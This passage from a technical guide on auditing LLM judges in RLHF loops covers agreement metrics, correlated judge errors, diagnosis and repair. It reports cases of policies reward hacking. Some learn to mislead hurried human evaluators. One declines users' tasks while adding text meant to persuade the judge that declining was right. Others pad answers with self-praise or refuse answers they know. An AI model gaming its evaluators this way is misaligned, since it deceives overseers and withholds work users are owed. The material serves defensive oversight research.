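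Long and colleagues' explanation is also harder to test because they chose the pairs with the widest gaps in each round, which were the clearest cases by the judge's own measure. If narrow gaps caused the disagreements, agreement should be lower on pairs with narrower gaps. But the judge and the practitioner agreed on 31 of the 40 pairs with the widest gaps and on 31 of the other 40. Agreement on the widest-gap pairs also fell, from 90% to 70%. These results are only weak evidence against gap size as the cause, because all 80 pairs came from the top of the judge's lists and the two halves may have had similar gaps.

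Two other explanations fit the numbers. One is that the judge's totals included scores for the coach's later replies in simulated continuations of the conversation, whereas the practitioner saw only the two replies and what came before. Once both replies were competent, those later scores would have decided more of the judge's preferences.

The clients had also changed. In a separate test with a fixed coach, the judge classified 14.5% of client turns as emotional for the client model used in round 3, and 50.5%, 82.5% and 50.5% for those used in rounds 6, 9 and 12. Agreement was lowest in round 9, when this share was highest. The judge may be less reliable about replies to upset clients, which would be a real fault and not a side effect of progress. With only four rounds, the match could be a coincidence.

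The study had only one rater, so it has no human ceiling, which is the rate at which two practitioners agree with each other. That rate would have helped to decide between these explanations. If two practitioners had also agreed on only 65% to 70% of the round 9 pairs, the judge would have been about as good as a person, but if they had agreed on 90%, the judge's lower agreement would have pointed to a fault.

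### How a change of mix lowers agreement

The mechanism that Long and colleagues propose works like the earlier shift from short to long answers, except that here the mix of easy and close pairs changes. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of easy pairs, where one output is clearly better, and on 70% of close pairs. In round 1, 80% of pairs are easy. By round 6 the policy seldom writes a bad output, so only 30% are. Overall agreement is then

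round 1: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

round 6: 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%

More labels would only confirm this fall of 12.5 points, because it is real. To find out whether the judge has changed, the team can *standardize* the result, which means recalculating each round's agreement with the first round's mix:

standardized agreement in round t = Σ wₖ × Aₖₜ

Here wₖ is the share of group k in round 1, and Aₖₜ is the judge's agreement with people on that group in round t. The table compares the example with a judge that really has become worse.

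| | Round 1 | Round 6: more close pairs | Round 6: worse judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of easy pairs | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Agreement on easy pairs | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Agreement on close pairs | 70% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Standardized agreement | 90% | 90% | 77.5% |

Standardizing requires enough pairs of each kind. If only 5% of pairs are easy in a late round, a random audit of 250 contains about 12 easy pairs, but they carry 80% of the weight in the standardized figure, so its margin of error is about 10 points. The team can reduce the margin by labeling extra easy pairs. If the policy no longer produces any, the team cannot measure how the judge would handle them.

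The team should still plot overall agreement next to the standardized figure. The policy learns from the current round's pairs, and in the middle column the judge disagrees with people on more than a fifth of them. Mistakes on close pairs do less harm than mistakes on easy ones, since the outputs are nearly equal in quality. But they still make training noisier, and a method that ignores how much the outputs differ in quality gives each mistake as much weight as a correct preference on an easy pair.

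#### Groups that hide a fault

Sorting pairs by the judge's own scores can hide the fault a team is looking for, though many teams will be tempted to do it because every pair already has these scores. Suppose the policy has learned to add a confident closing line to its weaker replies, and the judge overrates that line. In round 6, people still find 80 of every 100 pairs easy, but in 50 of those 80 the closing line raises the weaker reply's score nearly to that of the better one. Sorting by the judge's scores therefore puts only 30 pairs in the easy group and 70 in the close group. If agreement is 95% and 70% in these groups, the totals are the same as in the harmless example, and standardizing again gives 90%, even though the judge has become much worse at recognizing clear differences.

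People should therefore define the groups. Labelers can record how strongly they prefer the better output, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 2, or the team can use features independent of the judge, such as the type of task. If the judge's scores shift toward close pairs but the labelers' ratings don't, that is a warning.

#### Dividing by the human ceiling

Standardizing works only if the team can sort outputs into groups. If it can't, the team can instead divide the judge's agreement by the human ceiling for the same outputs. If outputs have become harder to rank, both the judge's agreement and the ceiling should fall.

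It is better to remove chance agreement before dividing. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behavior, a judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of labels, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. The ratio is 98%. With Cohen's kappa, the figures are 0.71 and 0.76, and the ratio is 93%. Chance agreement inflates the first ratio because it adds to both figures. For pairwise choices, where chance gives 50%, the corrected ratio is

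(judge–human agreement − 0.5) / (human–human agreement − 0.5)

Suppose two people agree on 92% of pairs in round 1 and 80% in round 6, while the judge agrees with a person on 90% and then 77.5%. After subtracting the 50% agreement expected by chance, the ratio of judge-human to human-human agreement goes from 0.95 to 0.92. The judge does almost as well relative to a human labeler as it did in round 1, even though its agreement fell by 12.5 points.

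Agreement between a judge and a person should be measured in the same way as agreement between two people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five model judges with three people on questions about culture. For task quality, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people (0.474). On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. When the judges were instead compared with the average of the three people, they appeared to do better than people on task quality, but only because raters usually correlate more strongly with a consensus than with one person.

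A ratio above 1 can be real, because the human ceiling is not an upper limit on the judge's agreement with labelers. If each labeler independently picks the more popular of two outputs 80% of the time, two labelers agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always picked the more popular output would agree with a labeler on 80%.

The ceiling also depends on how difficult the items are to judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people and a judge compared how persuasive arguments were, two people picked the same argument only 56% of the time. People were more consistent on pairs that the judge had given clearly different scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, the average correlation between pairs of the nine annotators was 0.967, so noise in the human labels could hardly explain a large disagreement with a judge.

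A ceiling estimated from a small sample makes the ratio unreliable. With only 50 second labels, the ratio of 0.92 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.45. If the labelers' standard hasn't changed, the team can get a better estimate by combining second labels from several rounds within each difficulty group.

### Steady agreement while training goes wrong

#### Faults too rare for a random audit

If a share q of outputs uses a trick that fools the judge, the chance that a random audit of n outputs contains none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 29% when q is 0.5% and n is 250. Even if the audit contains one or two, they change agreement by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. A separate sample of the judge's top-scored outputs is more likely to reveal them. If all of them are in the top 5%, they make up a tenth of that group, and labeling 50 outputs from it would almost certainly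 turn up at least one.

A judge's rare errors can do lasting damage if they all concern one kind of output. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Answers the judge accepted earned a reward of 1, rejected answers 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of the 17 correctly, but a judge with a strict threshold rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it still knew most of them.

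To confirm the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the 12 about former-state capitals. The trained model refused to answer questions about 5% of the other former-state capitals it had known when the list accepted all 12, and 90% when the list rejected them. Twelve verdicts are 1.6% of the training questions, so the two lists' agreement with the truth would differ by only 1.6 points. A random audit of 250 answers would include about four of the 12.

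The fault also becomes harder to detect, because once the policy answers "I don't know" to such questions, it no longer gives the judge correct answers to reject. A fresh audit would therefore find fewer false rejections than before. Overall accuracy and the refusal rate don't reveal the loss either. Models trained with a strict judge withheld known answers on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally frequent but random rejections, though the two groups differed in which questions they refused.

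Agreement counts every error equally, but some errors spread much further than others. Yue and Vance found that a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. The policy had mostly memorized those answers one question at a time, but it had turned the rejections of former-state capitals into a general rule. Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and the policy's refusals by kind afterward. They studied only short factual answers, so we don't yet know whether such faults spread the same way in longer responses.

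#### Labelers who fall for the same features

Human labels are a good check on a judge only if people notice what the judge misses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people, like model judges, tend to favor longer answers, and that people reward answers that match their beliefs. If the policy learns to impress both people and the judge, agreement can rise while quality stays the same. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a careful expert would accept 60 of the 100 outputs in each round.

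| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs that both accept | 60 | 60 |
| Bad outputs that both accept | 8 | 31 |
| Bad outputs that only the judge accepts | 4 | 1 |
| Bad outputs that only the labeler accepts | 4 | 1 |
| Bad outputs that both reject | 24 | 7 |
| Measured agreement | 92% | 98% |
| False acceptance rate by the labelers' standard | 14% | 13% |
| False acceptance rate by the expert's standard | 30% | 80% |

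Everything the team measures looks fine or improves, including human acceptance, which rises from 72% to 92%. The human ceiling wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a second labeler in a hurry would make the same mistakes. The team could find it by giving an expert as much time as needed to examine 50 outputs that both the judge and the labeler accepted. On average, the expert would reject about 6 of them in round 1 and 17 in round 6.

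In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can have this effect on real people. They used two tasks with known solutions. One was to answer questions about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write short programs. They trained a policy on each task with an imperfect reward meant to imitate human approval. For the questions, they tried two such rewards, one specific to the task and one learned from general chatbot preferences. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

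After training, people approved of more outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators hadn't become careless. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The reward for that task came from the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check programs. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the human ceiling of 0.63 between two evaluators, yet the policy trained on it became better at misleading people.

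A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how far these results apply to well-built training loops. It found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could reward answers only for being convincing, not for being correct. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so attempting correct answers had little benefit.

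Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result also depended on the model or the prompt. They did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

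The original human results still matter for audits because they show that hurried evaluators can accept many more wrong outputs after the policy changes, whatever caused the change. Three minutes was not enough to check an answer against a 5,000-token passage, which takes about 15 minutes to read. An audit has the same weakness if it gives labelers too little time or leaves out the documents they need.

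#### Second judges that share the first one's errors

Human labels are expensive, so teams often use another model to check the judge. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. It failed badly in experiments by Liu and colleagues from March 2026, which used gpt-oss-120b instead of human labelers as the gold standard.

The gold standard's scores revealed reward hacking in policies trained with judges that scored directly, but not in policies trained with judges that had learned to reason from the gold standard's own reasoning. Policies in the second group earned nearly the highest possible scores from their judge. Their gold-standard scores rose too, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so the run appeared successful on the charts.

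The researchers discovered the problem by reading the outputs. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had begun declining users' tasks and adding text meant to convince a judge that declining was correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to warn against this behavior, without success.

The same policy also fooled a third model, GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's instead of scoring responses one at a time. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The effect was weaker on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%, and policies based on two other models did not reach the same level.

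The judges' agreement with the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, before training did not predict how the policies would fail. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859 when it had learned from the gold standard's reasoning, and 0.851 when it had not. Policies trained with the first judge fooled the gold standard, while those trained with the second fooled only that judge. A team using gpt-oss-120b as its auditor would therefore have caught only the second problem.

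Shared errors are common even when nobody has trained a policy to exploit them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of responses that had trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The three are therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, by the earlier formula for several labels on the same prompt.

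Suppose an audit compares two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both are wrong on about 4.8%. The second judge therefore repeats about 60% of the first judge's errors, and comparing the two reveals only the other 40%.

Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product data, had 21 combinations of model and prompt that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. A majority vote doesn't remove an error that most of the judges share. When Yue and Vance combined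 five judges, the majority still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former-state capitals, and the two trained models refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the other capitals they had known.

It isn't clear how much it helps to choose the second judge from another company. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Although the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, disagreement with a small model is weak evidence that the leading model is wrong. The small models tested were wrong about a third of the time, so a small model would disagree with a leading one on about 35% of pairs, and the leading model would be wrong in only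 about one in eight of those cases.

All these correlations come from fixed test sets. In a training loop, optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that its judge overrates, and another judge could share more or fewer of those errors than it does on the test sets. The team can measure this overlap by having people label a random sample of outputs on which both judges agree, especially ones that both score highly.

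### Telling the explanations apart

The same trend can have harmless or harmful causes, and several causes can act at once. The table lists common patterns and applies once the team has ruled out chance with a new sample. "Overall agreement" means agreement measured in fresh audits.

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement falls, gold set steady | More close outputs; a policy that exploits the judge; rater drift | Standardize by human-rated difficulty, compare false acceptance rates, and relabel old outputs |
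| Overall agreement and the human ceiling fall together | Outputs that are harder to rank; less careful or less consistent labelers | Have the current labelers relabel old outputs in pairs: if they still agree with each other as often as before, the new outputs are harder |
| Agreement falls on the gold set but not on fresh outputs | An updated judge that now suits current outputs better; a worse judge facing easier outputs | Run the old and new judges on the same fresh outputs |
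| Overall agreement steady, judge's scores rise, human scores don't | Errors that have shifted from false rejections to false acceptances; a judge that uses its scale more generously | Compare false acceptance and false rejection rates, and check whether the judge's scores on the gold set have also risen |
| Overall agreement steady, judge and human scores both rise | A better policy; outputs that persuade both people and the judge | Give an expert unlimited time to check outputs that both accepted, and add tasks with known answers |
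| Overall agreement steady, but users complain about one kind of request | A fault confined to that kind; a few unusual cases | Label extra outputs of that kind, and compare refusals by kind with those of the starting policy |
| Overall agreement rises | A better judge; easier outputs; labelers who know the judge's verdict | Standardize to the first round's mix, run the old judge on the same outputs, and repeat some labels blind |
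| Two judges keep agreeing with each other | Both are right; both make the same errors | Have people label a random sample of the outputs on which they agree |

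## Finding the cause of a fall and repairing the loop

Once a second sample confirms that agreement fell, the team has to find the cause before repairing anything. If the raters have become careless, for example, retraining the judge to match them would spread their mistakes to every output the judge scores.

### The crossed comparison

A *crossed comparison* changes one thing at a time. The team runs both the original judge and the current judge on random samples of outputs from round 1 and the current round. The current raters also relabel some of the round 1 outputs without knowing that they are old. A stratified gold set can't replace the round 1 sample, because its mix of outputs differs from an audit's.

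Let A(J, D, H) be the agreement of judge J with raters H on outputs D, with 1 for round 1 and t for the current round. The fall then splits into three parts:

rater drift = A(J₁, D₁, H₁) − A(J₁, D₁, Hₜ)

policy shift = A(J₁, D₁, Hₜ) − A(J₁, Dₜ, Hₜ)

judge change = A(J₁, Dₜ, Hₜ) − A(Jₜ, Dₜ, Hₜ)

Each line starts from the figure the previous line ended with, so the three parts add up to the total fall. The table shows four hypothetical runs in which agreement fell from 88% to 76%.

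| | Policy shift | Judge change | Rater drift | Two causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, old outputs, original labels | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Original judge, old outputs, current raters | 88% | 88% | 76% | 88% |
| Original judge, new outputs, current raters | 76% | 88% | 76% | 81% |
| Current judge, new outputs, current raters | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Check: current judge, old outputs, original labels | 88% | 76% | 88% | 87% |

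In the first run, the judge and the raters stay the same, and agreement falls 12 points when only the outputs change. In the second, the original judge still agrees with the raters on 88% of the new outputs, so the new judge caused the fall. In the third, the current raters disagree with the original judge on 24% of the old outputs, twice as often as the first raters did, so the raters' standard has changed.

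In the fourth run, the outputs became harder for the original judge, which lowered agreement by 7 points, and an update to the judge lowered it by another 5. The last row shows why the team should test both judges on new outputs. On old outputs, the update lowered agreement by only 1 point, so a team that tested only on those would have called it harmless. The two effects can also cancel out. If harder outputs lower agreement by 8 points and an update raises it by 8, agreement stays at 88%, and only the crossed comparison shows either change.

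Li also crossed two causes, a worse product and a changed judge, but that rule produces a single result and can't show how much each cause contributed to a fall. The crossed comparison can, although its policy shift term doesn't show whether the new outputs are harder for everyone to judge or exploit the judge's errors. The human ceiling and the false acceptance rate help distinguish these two cases.

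Most of the comparison is cheap. The team already has human labels for both samples, so running two judges on them costs only computing time. Because both judges score the same outputs, the difference between them is also more precise than a difference between two audits. Suppose that on 250 new outputs only the original judge matches the raters on 10%, and only the current judge does on 5%. The difference is 5 points, with a standard error of

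√[(0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 250] = 2.4 points

Two separate samples of 250 would give 3.7. Even so, a five-point change in the judge is barely detectable. The team should use the confirmation sample here rather than the audit that triggered the alarm.

If a vendor has retired the original judge, the team can't run it on new outputs. The comparison is then incomplete, and the team has to rely on the check in the last row, which is too favorable if the current judge was trained on the old outputs.

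#### Faults in the code around the judge

Ordinary software faults can look like two of the three causes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes both kinds of fault, drawing on months of running programs that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a judge's score or its agreement with reference labels. In one case, the program replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the code that read its answers silently recorded a 3 for each one. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the broken prompt. This fault would appear as judge change in a crossed comparison.

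In the other case, a program that imported human labels marked a contract clause compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from its prompt to match the false labels. This would look like rater drift, even though the raters hadn't changed. Before blaming the judge or the raters, someone should count how many scores are default values and compare a few dozen stored labels with what the raters actually wrote.

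### What to do after an alarm

The team should first hold the next policy update and stop using all judge labels made since the last audit that passed, wherever the loop has stored them. Otherwise, a method that reuses old preference pairs would keep training on those labels after the repair. If the loop also trains the judge on human labels, rater drift puts the human labels in doubt too. The team can keep sampling outputs, since it needs them for the diagnosis.

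Next, the team looks for the last round that passed so it can return the policy to that checkpoint. In continuous training, suppose the audit passed at step 400 and failed at step 800, with a checkpoint saved every 50 steps. The team can find the first bad checkpoint among the seven in between by testing the middle one and halving the range each time. This takes three more audits, or 750 labels at 250 per audit. Going straight back to step 400 takes no new labels but may throw away up to 350 good steps, so it is better when training is cheap and labels are expensive. An audit can also pass by luck, so if agreement at step 400 was already near the alarm line, the team should go back further.

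The repair depends on the cause:

| Cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| Code fault | Fix the code and score the affected outputs again |
| Judge change | Restore the last judge that passed |
| Policy shift | Revise or retrain the judge with human labels on current outputs |
| Rater drift | Decide which standard is right, then retrain the raters or relabel and update the judge |
| Several causes | Fix code and labels first, then measure the judge again |

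The team then tests the repair on items that nobody used to make it. With 500 labels on new outputs, it could use 250 for the repair and keep 250 for the test. If the team tries six repairs, it should choose among them with the first 250 labels and test only the winner on the rest. It should also test the judge on old outputs, as VeriFine did.

After a good test result, the team does a short trial run, as it would when choosing a new judge. If human ratings of the trial policy's outputs rise along with the judge's scores, training can resume, followed by an early audit.

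Wahi's records show why a reviewer's approval can't replace the test. A language model reviewed each proposed prompt change before the system applied it. The system then measured the results and, if attempts to repair a bad change failed, returned to the last good prompt. Its automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these that made results worse, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

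### Thresholds and the cost of a pause

It is tempting to explain away a bad result when a deadline is near, so the team should write down its stopping rule before training. Let p be the probability that the judge is failing, C the cost of a needless pause, and L the cost of training for another round with a failing judge. A pause is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a needless pause wastes two days and a bad round wastes six, the team should pause once p exceeds 25%.

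Suppose that before each audit there is a 10% chance that agreement has dropped by ten points and a 90% chance that it hasn't changed. With 450 labels in round 1 and 250 in the current round, a measured fall of about 6 points raises the probability of a real drop to 25%. A fall of 8.6 points, the alarm line from the earlier budget, raises it to close to 80%. The team could therefore use two lines. At 6 points, it holds the update and labels a second sample. It rolls the policy back only if that sample confirms the fall. The lower line would cause a needless hold in about 3% of audits, or up to 15% of runs with five comparisons, which is acceptable if a hold lasts two days.

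Signals other than agreement can also be useful triggers. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes a judge that favored long answers. The developers had diversified the judge's training data, added adversarial examples and refined its architecture, but these measures often failed to prevent the bias from affecting training. They therefore watched for answers that grew longer and earned more reward without better results on the task, and recalibrated the judge as soon as they saw this. This trigger needs no human labels, but it catches only a bias that the team already expects.

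Stopping training late can make a policy much worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with judges that had a known bias. With a judge that favored self-praise, the judge's reward kept rising after a certain step while the reward without the bias fell or leveled off. The final policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bias. In a second setting, where the policy learned to follow detailed instructions, self-praise lowered the score on a related test from 33.3 to 23.7 but raised the score on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, from 8.5 to 10.5, so a team relying on Arena-Hard could have kept training. These scores are from the end of training, so they don't show how much of the loss an earlier stop would have prevented.

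The same experiments show that a flaw in the judge isn't always a reason to stop. Two of the biases caused no reward hacking in one of the two settings. The researchers suggest this was because the policy rarely produced the behavior those biases rewarded, though longer training might have changed that.

Frequent interruptions can also harm training. Ackermann and colleagues retrained their judge after every 100,000 training samples, and retraining it more often gave worse policies. They think this happens because each restart also resets the value function, PPO's running estimate of the reward to expect, which is inaccurate until training has rebuilt it. GRPO has no value function, so pauses may do less harm when training with it.

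### Revising the rubric

Editing the judge's prompt is the quickest repair and needs no training. Wahi tried it in six rounds on a judge that rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. The judge was too lenient. For example, it gave a 4 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used, while an expert gave it a 1. The table shows how often the judge's rating exactly matched the reference. The directory counts are calculated from the percentages.

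| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a second kind of leak | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

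Four rounds of ordinary rubric fixes brought no progress. In round 6, the rubric's wording stayed the same, but the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and exact matches rose by 9.3 points. Wahi argues that a judge that writes its score first then invents reasons to support it. The judge also has to follow the required order, whereas it can depart from the rubric.

The evidence for this gain is weaker than it looks in the table. The 9.3-point gain is over round 5, the worst round, and amounts to five more matching directories. The gain over the original prompt in round 1 is 5.6 points, or three directories. Even if round 6 lost none of round 5's matches, a two-sided sign test on five changes gives a p-value of 0.06. Each figure comes from a single run. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their ratings labeled the other 39. The change is still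 worth trying because it takes almost no effort, but a team should expect to measure the effect on its own judge.

The campaign also produced a clear case of overfitting. One prompt matched human ratings on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning but only 51.9% of all 54. If those 15 are part of the 54, the prompt matched 12 of the 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the gap may come from the model-made labels, but a team that tested the repair only on its tuning examples would have resumed training with a judge that was wrong on most other directories.

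### Retraining the judge on new outputs

When the policy has moved to outputs the judge was not trained on, the most direct repair is to collect new labels on those outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this relabelling in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer in place of people. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter judge on these choices, then trained the 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

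In the first round, the policy's score from the large model collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. When the policy was restarted each round, fourth-round policies still scored above zero after moving that far. The gap between the judge's scores and the large model's narrowed every round, but the gains shrank, and most methods improved little after the third round. After four rounds, policies still exploited the judge's errors to some extent, so a retrained judge needs audits as much as the first one did.

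Training each judge on all the labels so far worked best, clearly better than using only the latest ones. But by round 4 this judge had four times as much data as one trained on only the latest labels, which probably explains much of its lead. With the amount of data held constant, a mixture of old and new labels was only slightly better than the latest labels alone. Old labels are therefore worth keeping, mainly because they add data. Averaging the old judges' scores or weights was no better than using the newest judge when the judges were small, but larger judges benefited more.

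#### Restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for the policy in each new round. The first was the original policy, from before any reinforcement learning. The second was the latest policy. The third was a compromise that mixes the weights of two policies:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × latest policy

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the latest training to keep.

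Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest version exploited the judge again in round 2, and their average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4, even with newly trained judges. Long training had made their outputs less varied, so the new judge had few differences to compare. Mixing weights gave steady improvement on average but couldn't fix the worst runs.

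This is the best evidence for rolling the policy back as well as repairing the judge. A full restart discards everything the policy has learned, so returning to the last checkpoint that passed is a reasonable compromise, though Wolf and colleagues didn't test it. They used very small models and simulated labelers whose standard never changed.

#### Making old labels go further

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the judge without new labels. They retrained it on the original pairs but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

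weight = [πₜ(better) × πₜ(worse)] / [π₁(better) × π₁(worse)]

Here π₁ and πₜ are the probabilities that the first and current policies give to each response. On a summarization task, a separate reward model scored the policy's summaries above reference summaries in 62.9% of cases with ordinary training and 73.6% when the judge was retrained twice, averaged over three runs.

After each retraining, the researchers also changed the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference point, so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the first. This change accounts for about two thirds of the gain. In a test with one run per setting, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%.

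The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that had become 1,000 times as likely counted less than 1% more. A larger exponent would correct more of the shift but make the judge depend on very few pairs. The method also can't supply labels for kinds of output that the first policy never wrote, and the judge often fails on those. It is a useful stopgap while people label new outputs.

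### Consistency between successive judges

In a loop where the judge changes every round, a team can compare each judge with the one before, which needs no human labels. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, built this into training. As in the earlier work on self-rewarding, one model both wrote and ranked the responses. For each prompt, the current model and its predecessor ranked the same five responses. C is the share of pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The model then learned from its best and worst response to each prompt with the loss

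C × loss(best preferred) + (1 − C) × loss(worst preferred)

If C is close to 1, the model learns its own ranking almost at full strength. If C is 0.5, the two terms balance and the model learns no preference. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
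| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 2, plain self-rewarding | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

CREAM prevented the collapse of Llama 2, but measuring consistency may not have been the reason. A version with a fixed value of C, chosen by trial, reached 50.0% with Llama 2. The fixed version reached 81.3% with Llama 3, so the measured value added more for that model.

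By the second round with Llama 3, successive CREAM judges put 92% of pairs in the same order, compared with 46% for plain self-rewarding. Yet their accuracy at picking the better response was at most 70% in separate tests. Both can be true because two judges can share their mistakes. When they disagree on a pair, exactly one is right, so if they agree on a share c of pairs,

average accuracy = share on which both are right + (1 − c) / 2

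When c is 92%, the two judges' average accuracy could be anything from 4% to 96%. If each judge is right on 70% of pairs, both are wrong on 26%, so more than a quarter of the verdicts they agree on are mistakes. Low consistency is more informative because it limits how accurate the judges can be. Two judges that agree on only 46% of pairs can't average more than 73% accuracy, so at least one of them needs attention.

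Training can also raise consistency without improving the judge, since a judge that never changes agrees perfectly with its predecessor. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a worse problem in models that reward themselves. Most of their reward errors are rewards for wrong answers, and if the reward closely follows the model's own confidence, training reinforces confident mistakes. The study's remedy made the reward depend less on confidence, and the resulting models were about 96% as accurate as models trained with an answer key. Consistency is therefore a reasonable way to limit the damage from doubtful labels, but a rise in consistency doesn't show that a repair worked.

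### Starting a new series after a repair

A repaired judge uses its scale differently, so its scores need a new line on the chart. To connect the two lines, the team has both judges score the same saved outputs from several rounds. Here is a hypothetical example with average scores out of 10:

| Outputs | Old judge | Repaired judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Round 6 | 7.4 | 6.1 | −1.3 |
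| Round 7, after the repair | 6.9 | 6.5 | −0.4 |

Someone who joined the lines without this overlap would see a drop from 7.4 in round 6 to 6.5 in round 7. The repaired judge's scores rose from 6.1 to 6.5 over the same two rounds. By its scores, the policy also appears to have gained only 0.3 points between rounds 1 and 6, compared with 1.4 by the old judge's scores.

The team can't convert old scores by subtracting a constant, because the repair lowered the scores of only the outputs that the old judge had overrated, and these were much more common in round 6 than in round 1. It is better to run the repaired judge on saved outputs from every earlier round. With 300 outputs from each of six rounds, that takes 1,800 calls, or about $3 at the price in Li's study.

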